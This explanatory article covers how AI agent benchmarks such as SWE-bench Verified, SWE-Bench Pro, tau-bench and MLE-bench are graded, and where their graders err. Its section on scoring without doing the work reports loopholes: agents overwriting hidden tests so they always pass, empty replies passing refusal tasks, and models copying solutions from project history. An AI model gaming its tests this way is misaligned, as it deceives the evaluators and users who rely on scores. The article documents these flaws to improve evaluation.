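# What AI agent benchmarks can and cannot measure, given how they are graded

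## How an agent's run becomes a score

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser and responding to the results. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks and a procedure for scoring each attempt. Developers use the scores to compare their models with others, and governments and independent researchers use them to track what AI can do.

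Earlier tests of language models mostly used questions with known answers, so grading only required comparing a letter or a short piece of text with the answer key. An agent may instead produce a program, a set of edited files or a changed database, and many versions of each are usually acceptable. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the special difficulty of agent benchmarks to these unstructured results and to the elaborate setup that the tasks need.

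### One task, from instruction to score

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a simple coding task. A web application has a security flaw that lets anyone log in by leaving the password field empty, and the agent is instructed to fix it.

Before the agent starts, the benchmark's software prepares an environment, here an isolated computer with a fresh copy of the application's code, and gives the agent tools for reading files, editing them and running tests. The agent opens the login code, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the error messages and changes something else. A run is one such attempt, from the first instruction until the agent stops or hits a limit on steps, time or cost. The software logs everything the agent writes, does and sees during the run, and this log is the run record (papers call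 it a trajectory, trace or transcript). The submission is the finished product the agent hands in, here the changed code.

A grader is any procedure that turns a submission, the end state of the environment or a run record into a score. In this example, the grader relies mainly on two tests. One tries to log in with an empty password and the other with no password value at all, and the application must refuse both. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that Anthropic also describes, takes its tasks from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. It also requires that the repair not break tests that passed before. The agent's claims about its own work don't affect this kind of grading. If a flight-booking agent says it has booked the flight, the grader still checks the database for the reservation.

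Each run of a task produces a result of 1 or 0, which depends on both the model and its harness (or scaffold), the program that passes on instructions, carries out tool calls and returns the results. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that the model Devstral-2 solved an average of 63.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with one harness and 34.9% with another, using the same sampling settings.

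Evaluators compute a benchmark score by averaging results over all tasks, and preferably over repeated runs of each task. If an agent succeeds in c of m runs on a given task, its score is the average of c/m over all N tasks. Researchers call this pass@1, the chance of solving a task in one attempt. Most of them run each task only once. To test how reliable single-run scores are, Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve combinations of model, harness and settings on all 500 tasks ten times, for 60,000 runs in total. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature zero, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable. A reported gain of two or three points from a single round may therefore be noise. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a later study of coding agents, cites the Bjarnason group's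 estimate that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs per task, and a 1-point gain four times as many, about 36.

Repeated runs also let evaluators estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k do. Suppose an agent solves a task in 6 of 10 runs. There are 120 ways to draw 3 of those runs. Only 4 of the draws contain nothing but failures, so pass@3 is 116/120, or about 97%. In 20 of them all three runs succeeded, so pass^3 is about 17%. The same ten runs therefore give a score of 60%, 97% or 17%, depending on the measure. For one agent that Bjarnason and colleagues studied, pass@1 was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%. Pass@k suits a user who can check several attempts and keep one that works, while pass^k suits a company whose agent talks to customers unsupervised.

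### What each kind of grader looks at

**Tests and end-state checks** are the most common form of submission grading, which scores only the finished work or the final state of the environment. The grader runs the code or inspects the database. It does not check how the agent got there, including whether it understood the problem or broke a rule. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for office and professional work, describes a customer-service benchmark called CXBench that scores the process separately because an agent can reach the correct final state without giving a disclosure that the rules require.

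**A number to be improved**, such as a program's speed or the accuracy of a trained model's predictions, replaces the pass-or-fail verdict. Unlike a pass mark, it distinguishes an adequate submission from a better one. It still measures only one property of the finished work, so a fast program that nobody can maintain scores as well as an equally fast one that is easy to read.

**Checkpoint grading** scores an agent by how many predefined intermediate results it reached. For the login task, these might be finding the faulty function, writing a test that reproduces the flaw, and fixing it. This distinguishes an agent that got most of the way from one that failed at once. But it cannot credit progress along a route that the task's author did not foresee, and Anthropic's engineers report that agents regularly find such routes.

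A benchmark that grades with checkpoints or points can report two headline figures, which can differ widely. The completion rate is the share of tasks finished in full. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints or points earned across all tasks, including unfinished ones. An agent that earns nine points out of ten on every task has a partial score of 90% and a completion rate of zero. *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a personal computer, reports both.

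**Experts and model judges** grade work that no simple test can check, such as a market analysis. A model judge is a language model used as a grader, often with a written list of criteria called a rubric. It costs less than an expert, but its verdicts on the same work can vary, and Anthropic advises calibrating it against human graders. Benchmarks differ in what they give the judge. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long office tasks across several languages, the model judge receives the finished deliverable but not the run record, so it cannot notice a reckless step that left no trace in the deliverable. The judge in *MyPCBench* can notice such a step because it receives every action and screenshot. Neither judge sees what happens once somebody relies on the work.

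Designers often combine these methods, for instance by requiring the tests to pass and asking a model judge about the quality of the code.

### When a score means what it should

The target capability is the ability a benchmark's designers want to measure. For the login task, it might be finding and repairing security flaws in unfamiliar code. Zhu and colleagues set out two conditions that must both hold for the score to be a reliable measure of the target capability.

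Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the target capability. Suppose the login application comes with a forgotten backup folder that contains a later version with the flaw already repaired. An agent that knows nothing about security could copy the repaired file into the application. The tests would be right to accept the result because the flaw is gone, but the folder is a shortcut, a way to earn the score without using the target capability. Task validity can also fail when a broken tool or a missing file makes the task impossible for an agent that has the capability.

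Outcome validity means that the grader marks a task as solved if and only if the agent solved it. Suppose there is no backup folder and the instruction covers every kind of blank password. The agent writes a repair that rejects an empty field but admits anyone who types a single space. Neither test tries a space, so the grader accepts the bad repair, which is a false pass. If the tests had required an error message with specific wording that the instruction never mentioned, they would have rejected good repairs, and each of those rejections would be a false fail.

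The two conditions connect capability to solving the task, and solving the task to a positive verdict. If either fails, we can't reliably infer capability from the verdict. Such failures are common. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found problems with outcome validity in seven and with task validity in seven.

### Choosing an approach and carrying it out

Even a benchmark that meets both conditions may measure a narrower ability than its name suggests, because most work involves two kinds of difficulty. Approach choice is deciding which method, hypothesis or design to pursue before its result is known. Execution is carrying out that choice well. Suppose a homeowner finds a damp patch on a bedroom wall. The cause might be a blocked gutter, a leaking pipe or condensation, and each calls for a different remedy. Deciding to start with the gutter is approach choice,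 and clearing it thoroughly is execution. Someone who is good at only one of these might clear the gutter thoroughly when the pipe is leaking, or correctly suspect the pipe but botch the repair.

Checking whether the wall is dry after three months tests whether the builder chose the right repair and did it well, but gives one result for both skills. Checking only that the gutters are clean tests execution alone. If the homeowner's note says "clear the gutter", the homeowner has already chosen the repair, so the builder's judgment isn't tested. The login task is close to this last case, because its instruction identifies the flaw and leaves mainly the repair to the agent.

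AI researchers often call skill at choosing an approach "taste". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecast of when AI will automate its own development, has separate parameters for research taste and coding ability. Taste is much harder to score than coding ability.

### Which differences can reach the score

Two agents could fix the login flaw in very different ways. One reads the code, finds the faulty check and corrects it in a single edit. The other makes forty edits more or less at random until the tests pass. As long as they submit equivalent code, the tests give them equal scores, and averaging over more runs will not separate them. A judge that reads the run record could tell them apart. So could a tight limit on steps, because the second agent would sometimes run out before it found the fix. *MyPCBench*, for example, stops every run after 100 turns and also reports how much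 of the rubric an agent satisfies per step.

A difference between two agents can change the score only if it changes something the grader receives and the grader's criteria take that change into account. The central question about any benchmark is therefore which differences can change its score.

The grader also influences which tasks enter the benchmark. A task needs a precise specification and an automatic check to become a benchmark item, as Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that deciding to automate grading can push evaluators towards abilities that are easy to score automatically and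 away from the ones they care about.

### Where the scores go

These worries matter beyond technical circles because policy analysts, industry leaders and forecasters use the results. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, publishes a graph of how long the tasks that agents can complete would take a human. Policy analysts and industry leaders cite it as evidence of rapid progress, according to Kapoor and colleagues. In November 2026 METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was running at very roughly twice its earlier pace. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that this pace was measured by scores on well-specified tests. Days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They now expect AI that can replace a company's human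 AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and they name METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change.

Naam disputes that chain of inference in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that judging success or failure mechanically biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks, and that forecasts built on them overestimate what AI can do in messier real work. A few months earlier, the forecasters themselves had listed "huge weaknesses" in relying on one such measure, METR's task lengths, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One was that nobody knows what length would correspond to a fully automated programmer.

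Purchasing decisions also depend on scores. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), presents sound evaluation practice as informing decisions to buy and deploy AI. Bjarnason and colleagues observe that a reported improvement of three points might persuade a company to adopt a new model, but a difference of that size is within the range that chance alone produced in their experiment. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, add that a score is less useful for such decisions when agents can raise it by exploiting loopholes without getting better at the skill being tested.

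Safety decisions may carry the highest stakes. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who read METR's November findings as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. Regulators have also started to ask how models are evaluated. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evidence that model evaluations are reproducible and valid, both within the test and beyond it.

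## Grading the finished work with tests and end-state checks

### How hidden tests grade a code change

SWE-bench, the parent of SWE-bench Verified, appeared in 2023 and set a pattern that several later coding benchmarks follow. Its tasks come from bug reports ("issues") in 12 Python projects. A developer had already fixed each bug with a pull request (a proposed set of changes) that included tests for the fix. The agent gets the issue's text and the code as it was before the fix, but the tests are hidden from it.

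One such task, which Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, use as an example, comes from Django, a framework for building websites. A date-selection form crashed when a request supplied an enormous year, month or day, and the issue asked for the crash to stop. The agent explores the code, edits it and submits a patch, which is a record of the lines it changed. The grader applies the patch to the old code and runs two groups of tests:

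- **Tests that must begin to pass.** These fail on the old code and pass once the problem is gone. In the Django task, one of them sends an enormous date to the form.
- **Tests that must keep passing.** These already passed before the fix. If one now fails, the patch has broken something else.

The patch counts as a solution only if every test in both groups passes, and a single failure gives the task a zero.

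Evaluators also have to isolate the test environment. The research group Epoch AI runs its own version of SWE-bench Verified, the screened edition of the benchmark. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the group cuts off network access and deletes the project's later history because it contains the human solution. The group also tells the model not to modify the tests. An agent that renamed a method and updated the visible tests to match might have written sound code, but it would fail because the grader uses the original tests, which still call the method by its old name.

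### How an end-state check compares records

When an agent's job is to change records, the grader can compare the final records with the ones that should exist. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) grades customer service agents this way at a simulated shop and a simulated airline. A language model plays the customer. The agent has tools for looking up and changing orders or bookings, and a document of the company's rules.

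One simulated customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or only the exchange, she wants the one that saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The designers recorded in advance that the one correct change is to return the water bottle. When the conversation ends, the grader checks that the final database is identical to the one this change would produce, and that the agent's messages contain both savings amounts, "54.04" and "41.64". Each check gives 1 or 0, and the grader multiplies them, so the agent must pass both. Otherwise, the agent can use any wording and make any number of lookups.

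Comparing the whole database also catches unwanted changes. If the agent returns the water bottle but also cancels an unrelated order, the final database differs from the expected one and the run fails. AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate everyday apps, uses separate tests to catch unwanted changes. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) lists AppWorld's tests as covering both task completion and unintended changes.

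The result of a desktop task is harder to compare because it may be a spreadsheet or a report, which can have many acceptable versions. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual checker as a small program that opens the file and tests selected properties, such as whether the totals match and the rows are in order.

Zhu and colleagues give three rules for comparing states. The expected result must include every state a successful agent could produce. The check must cover things that should have stayed the same as well as things that should have changed. The state must be complex enough that a trivial or random change is unlikely to match it.

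### What earns credit and what goes unseen

Both methods grade whether the finished work functions in the ways the designer specified and can check, regardless of how the agent produced it. The advantages are that the same submission normally gets the same result every time, the checks take few resources to run, and an unusual solution scores as well as a conventional one if it works.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge this drawback in their own grader. An agent that issues a return without first asking the customer to confirm it breaks the shop's policy but can still pass. Tests on code similarly don't measure whether the code is readable or fits the rest of the project, which maintainers consider when they review a patch.

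Checking programs can miss errors in even the main content of a document. Shi and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, used coding models to write 603 checkers for office tasks. All of them gave full marks to the reference answers, which is the usual sanity test. The team then took 38 tasks and corrupted the most important number in each finished document. None of the 38 checkers failed the corrupted version. In 25 cases the score stayed at 100%. In the other 13 the checker detected the wrong number, but that number was one of many items in a weighted average, so the total fell by only 0.4% to 10.7%. The team proposes making the crucial facts a strict condition for passing and testing every checker on deliberately damaged work.

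### Making a task checkable

A test calls a function by name and compares its output with an expected value. If the agent chooses the name and the output format, a good solution may fail, so somebody has to settle both before the agent starts.

SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI released as a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, includes details that the tests depend on in its instructions. It has 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, and the reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) explain in *SWE-Bench Pro* that people rewrote each issue as a problem statement and added a list of requirements based on the tests. If a task involves new classes or functions, the instructions also give the names that the tests expect. Without these names, they write, a valid solution with a different interface commonly fails.

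The added detail changes what the benchmark measures. A developer who receives only the original issue has to decide where the fix belongs, what new functions it needs and how they should behave in cases that nobody mentioned. In SWE-Bench Pro, the designers have already made many of these choices about approach. Deng and colleagues describe the benchmark as a test of carrying out a repair from detailed instructions rather than of resolving ambiguity, and they call a version without the requirements "potentially interesting". The agent still has some freedom, since the requirements are meant to describe behaviour and leave the implementation open.

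The requirements sometimes go further than that. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, examined 100 randomly chosen tasks and found that the lists of requirements often contained implementation details that no test checked. Such details take decisions away from the agent without making the grading more accurate. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), which adapts tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and two other coding benchmarks, SWE Atlas and DeepSWE, describes all three as giving full instructions, including the expected interface, with graders designed around that interface.

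End-state checks create the same pressure. If a customer in τ-bench didn't say how they wanted to pay, two competent agents could leave the database in different states, and a check against a single correct state would fail one of them. To prevent this, Yao and colleagues ran trial conversations, including more than 40 for each shop task, and rewrote the customer's instructions until they were confident that only one outcome was possible. This made the check reliable, but it also gave the simulated customers unusually definite wishes.

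Missing details are hard to add afterwards. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an attempt to repair tasks in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks in the style of SWE-bench, by stating the missing requirement without revealing the solution. A repair succeeded only if two models detected no leak of the solution and the repaired task passed a repeat audit. Only 184 of 588 attempts met both conditions.

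### Tests that fit only one solution

In the Django date task, the hidden test requires the form's code to return exactly the text "0-0-0" when the date is too large. This value does not appear in the issue. A developer could reasonably stop the crash by returning the date as the user entered it, which the form already did for other invalid dates, but that fix would fail the test.

OpenAI describes a more extreme case in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The tests for a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation` that the issue doesn't mention. A patch that implements the same function under another name fails because the test file crashes while loading. In a task from the mathematics library sympy, the original pull request fixed three separate problems and its tests cover all three, but the agent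 receives a description of only one.

These failures all occur because the developers wrote their tests to confirm one particular fix, and nobody expected the tests to be used to grade other people's solutions.

Aggarwal and Hu tried to measure how often tests reject reasonable fixes. They gave two language models the instructions and tests for each task and asked whether every reasonable fix would pass. They flagged a task if both models answered no. On tasks already known to have sound or overly strict tests, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the rest.

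Flagged tasks might just be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests for those tasks and then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, of which 61% passed. But more patches pass looser tests even when the original tests were fair. When the model had to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and many of those that Aggarwal and Hu inspected were incomplete. They therefore treat the gains as an upper bound. If every regraded pass were deserved, each of the top 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or roughly 7 to 12 percentage points.

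### Tests that accept bad work

Tests can also be too weak. Another Django task requires changing how the software passes a password to a database program. The original test uses only a text password. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found 25 patches that pass this test but mishandle a password stored as a number. They had language models write plausible but wrong patches for each task, and then write tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected about one in five (2,184 of 11,041) of the 30 leading agents' patches that had passed the original tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

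The password example also shows how hard it is to tell whether a test catches a real mistake or checks for something the task didn't ask for. Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so it could be unfair to fail an agent for not handling them.

Another check avoids part of this difficulty by using the developers' own tests. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied three coding agents and found that 7.8% of all patches were counted as correct even though they failed the developers' test suite. They also found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the reference solution in some situation. The 29.6% is not an error rate, because two correct programs can differ where the issue doesn't specify the behaviour.

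### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI had tried to remove faulty tasks in 2024 by hiring software developers to screen the original benchmark for unfair tests and unclear issues (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*). Three developers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI reported that many faults remained. At least six engineers had reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Overly strict tests affected 35.5% of the 138 tasks, tests for functions that the issue didn't request affected 18.8%, and other problems affected 5.1%. The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model struggled with. About 82 tasks were flawed, or 16% of the benchmark, but OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%,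 and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue never specified, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of Django. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The LessWrong post, published the next day, urged people not to switch.

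OpenAI came to a similar view some months later. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which Aggarwal and Hu date to July 2026, reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which then went through two reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times inside its code repository, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task, forming their own opinion before they saw the automated analysis, and judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%.

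The audit sorts the flaws into four kinds:

- **Overly strict tests** demand implementation details that the instructions don't mention.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested function. The LessWrong post gives an example from the forum software NodeBB, where users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one.
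- **Misleading prompts** point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions asked for one space where the hidden test expected two.

Low-coverage tests cause false passes, while the other flaws mainly cause false fails. The engineers found low coverage in 9.4% of the benchmark, but the automated pipeline found it in only 4.1%, which suggests that the pipeline was worse at detecting what a test had left out. Both reviews covered only the tasks that the filter had selected, so neither count includes flaws in the other 445 tasks.

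OpenAI reports that frontier models' pass rate on these 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That rise is hard to interpret. A pass rate of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but the pipeline judged 200 tasks broken, which leaves only 531 sound ones. At least 56 passes must therefore have come from tasks judged broken, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Weak tests could explain some of these passes, and in others the agents may have guessed the unstated details or already known them. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark in mid-June because some models copied the solution from the project's history.

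The starting score of 23.3% is uncertain too. It matches GPT-5's score in the launch results from Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, but Deng and colleagues later reported 41.8% for GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting, on the same public tasks with the same harness. Part of the eight-month rise may therefore reflect changes in how evaluators ran the models.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and named no replacement. It called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. DeepSWE, which Artificial Analysis adopted in June, comes close to this. Its 113 tasks are original, and its hand-written graders check observable behaviour rather than requiring a particular implementation, according to Epoch AI.

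### What an agent can score without doing the work

Zhu and colleagues checked a wider range of benchmarks for similar faults, using what they call the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Some of their most striking results concern agents that do nothing useful.

In τ-bench's airline section, 19 of the 50 tasks (38%) are requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The correct end state for these tasks is an unchanged database, so an agent that returns an empty response passes all of them without reading the airline's rules. That was enough to beat an agent based on GPT-4o and, according to Zhu's talk *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which scored 35%. In another 2% of the airline tasks, the grader only searches the agent's messages for a piece of text from the database, so an agent that pastes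 in the whole database will pass.

SWE-Lancer, which uses freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the computer the agent worked on. The password prevented the agent from reading the files but not from overwriting them, so an agent could replace every test with one that always passes and score 100% without completing any jobs.

KernelBench grades AI-written kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, by comparing their output with that of a correct program on random inputs. The grader varied the numbers in those inputs but never their shape or memory layout. Kernels that worked for only one shape therefore passed, and the benchmark overstated the share of correct kernels by about 31 percentage points.

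An outdated check can instead lower an agent's score. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary desktop software, and some of its graders relied on particular elements of live websites. After those sites changed, 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section no longer worked, which lowered one leading agent's score in that section by 28 points.

These results apply to the benchmark versions that Zhu and colleagues examined in 2025, and the researchers caution that later revisions may behave differently. They repaired one benchmark themselves, CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. It had credited one type of attack whenever a certain command appeared in the database log, even if the command never ran. Fixing this and a second fault reduced overestimation by 33 points. Epoch AI notes that SWE-bench's developers have also fixed many tasks that would not run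 reliably, and OSWorld now has a successor, OSWorld 2.0. Aggarwal and Hu describe a revision of SWE-Bench Pro that changes 102 tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow. A published score is therefore hard to interpret without the benchmark's version.

### How grading errors change a score

A short formula shows how the two kinds of error combine. Let p be the true success rate, the share of submissions that really solve their task. The false-fail rate is the share of good submissions that the grader rejects, and the false-pass rate is the share of bad submissions that it accepts. Then:

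observed rate = p × (1 − false-fail rate) + (1 − p) × (false-pass rate)

The first part counts the good submissions that pass, and the second part adds the bad ones that pass as well. Suppose a grader has a false-fail rate of 10% and a false-pass rate of 15%:

| True success rate | Good work that passes | Bad work that passes | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 15% | 15% |
| 40% | 36% | 9% | 45% |
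| 60% | 54% | 6% | 60% |
| 100% | 90% | 0% | 90% |

The score is too high for the weaker agents and too low for the strongest. At a true rate of 60%, the errors cancel and the score is exactly right, although a tenth of the passes are still undeserved. The errors also shrink the differences between agents. Each percentage point of real improvement adds only 0.75 points to the score (1 − 0.10 − 0.15), so a true gap of 20 points appears as 15. A perfect agent scores 90%, and an observer could easily attribute the missing 10% to the agent.

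The false-pass rate, the share of bad submissions that the grader accepts, is easy to confuse with the share of passes that are false. For the agent with a true rate of 40%, the false-pass rate is 15%, but 9 of the 45 points the agent scores, or one in five, come from bad work. The one-in-five figure from Yu and colleagues is a share of passes, so it can't go into the formula as a false-pass rate.

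An evaluator who knew the error rates could reverse the formula by subtracting the false-pass rate from the observed score and dividing by one minus the sum of the two error rates. This works only if the rates are the same for all the agents and tasks, and the evidence suggests they aren't. If the rates were fixed and added up to less than 100%, a better agent would always get a higher score, so correcting the errors would never change a ranking. But the stronger tests from Yu and colleagues moved the top agent to fifth place, and the looser tests from Aggarwal and Hu would change the rank of 28 of the 30 leading submissions.

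Datacurve, the company that makes DeepSWE, had a model judge review agents' work on 30 randomly chosen tasks each from SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that SWE-Bench Pro's graders rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, against 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE. Datacurve was comparing its own product with a rival on a small sample. Still, if its figures for SWE-Bench Pro held for every agent, even a perfect one could score no more than 76%. Putting the top reported score of 80.3% into the reversed formula gives an impossible true success rate of 106%. Either the 30 tasks were unrepresentative or the top-scoring model had a smaller share of its correct solutions rejected than the agents in Datacurve's sample. The second could happen if the model had learned which function names and error messages the hidden tests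 expect, which would raise its score even if its repairs were no better.

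## Scoring the finished work by a number to be improved

Some work has no natural pass mark, because a program could usually run faster or a model could usually predict more accurately. For such work, a designer can give the agent a metric and score the best submission it produces within a budget.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a small language model in its raw state, a target test, and ten hours on one H100, a processor widely used to train AI. The agent has to post-train the model, meaning train it further to do well on the test. It has web access but no starter code or training data. In one published run, the agent was Claude Opus 4.5 and the target was HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The agent first tested the raw model on 20 problems, and it scored 0%. The agent then began training on about 203,000 examples but lost almost six hours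 when that attempt timed out. It cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the model reached 28.7%. A last round of training, started with 48 minutes left, raised the score to 37.3%.

Both trained versions would have passed with a pass mark of 25% and failed with one of 50%, but the metric shows that the later one was better. The metric also leaves the agent free to use any data and any training method, as long as it doesn't train on the test questions or swap in a different model.

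### What the agent sees and what counts

An agent needs a way to tell whether a change helped. If it tests every version on the data used to grade it, it will tend to pick one that happens to suit those particular examples, a problem known as overfitting. The usual remedy is to split the data, so that the agent develops its work against a validation set and the grader scores it on a separate test set.

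*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. Kaggle keeps a public leaderboard, which competitors see during the contest, and a private one that decides the result. *MLE-bench* grades against the private leaderboard because submissions sometimes overfit the public one. Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a contest, so for those contests Chan and colleagues made new test sets, usually by holding back 10% of the public training data.

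Human competitors could often submit up to five times a day and see a public score each time. MLE-bench agents get only a tool that checks whether the file is valid, so they have to estimate their progress from the training data. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), agents see a validation score for every submission but never the test score. PostTrainBench separates validation and test data less strictly. In the run above, the agent checked its progress on up to 150 problems from HumanEval, the benchmark used to grade it. A model judge looks for runs that trained on test questions, and any run it flags gets the raw model's score.

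The designer also has to decide which submission counts. In TasteVal the agent can mark one as official, and otherwise the one with the best validation score counts. Choosing well is part of the work, and when Chan and colleagues graded an agent's "best" solution every hour, its medal count sometimes fell because the harness had replaced a good solution with a worse one. In the same study, OpenAI's o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of contests with one attempt and 34.1% with eight, but the higher figure is based on having someone who already knows the test scores pick the best attempt.

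Scores also depend on the time limit. On MLE-bench's leaderboard, an agent called PiEvolve won medals in 52.0% of contests when given 12 hours for each and 61.3% when given 24. In PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.5 levelled off after about five hours while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to the ten-hour limit, so a different time limit can change the gap between two agents.

### Putting different metrics on one scale

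A benchmark may measure seconds in one task and accuracy in another. To combine them, designers often rescale each result against a naive baseline (a weak solution that takes no skill) and an expert baseline:

rescaled score = (agent − naive) / (expert − naive)

Suppose the naive solution scores 60, the expert 80 and the agent 75. The agent's rescaled score is 15/20, or 0.75. If the designer recruits a stronger expert who reaches 90, the same work gets 15/30, or 0.5. With the original expert and a naive solution that scored 40, it would get 35/40, or about 0.88. A rescaled score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who the expert was and what they had to work with.

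Benchmarks differ widely in what they compare agents' results with. Jaffe and Sherburn use the best attempt by at least two paid experts, who had the same computing budget as the agents. MLE-bench uses the results of Kaggle competitors, who often had weeks or months but worked with older tools. PostTrainBench compares the model the agent trained with the developer's official version, which took far more computing power to train but also had to be good at many things. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which had only one test to prepare for, trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling (writing correct requests to software tools), against 67% for the version Google trained as a general assistant.

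The formula has no upper limit, so an agent that goes twice as far as the expert scores 2. That is useful when agents overtake people, but one extreme result can dominate an average. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MLS-Bench*, use a curve that flattens instead. For metrics with no upper bound, the worst human method in a task scores 0, the best scores 0.5, and no result can exceed 1. If r is the score from the simple formula, with those two methods as the baselines, theirs works out as (3^r − 1)/(3^r + 1):

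| Raw result | Simple rescaling | MLS-Bench curve |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (worst human method) | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| 80 (best human method) | 1 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 120 | 3 | 0.93 |

MLS-Bench also tests each submission in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. It combines the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and then takes the root, so a method that fails in one setting can't make up for it in the others. Scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.4, where an ordinary average would give 0.57.

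### RE-Bench and MLE-bench

RE-Bench, from METR, consists of seven difficult problems in machine-learning engineering. METR told human experts to get the highest score they could in eight hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR used the benchmark for its graph of task lengths. The graph needs a pass or a fail for each run, so METR set the pass mark at the average score of human runs that lasted seven to nine hours. An agent just above that average and one far above it both pass, which discards much of what the metric measured. METR also combined the seven tasks with others into a pool of 170, so the graph doesn't show results on them separately. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 had a 50% chance of completing tasks from that pool that took people about 110 minutes.

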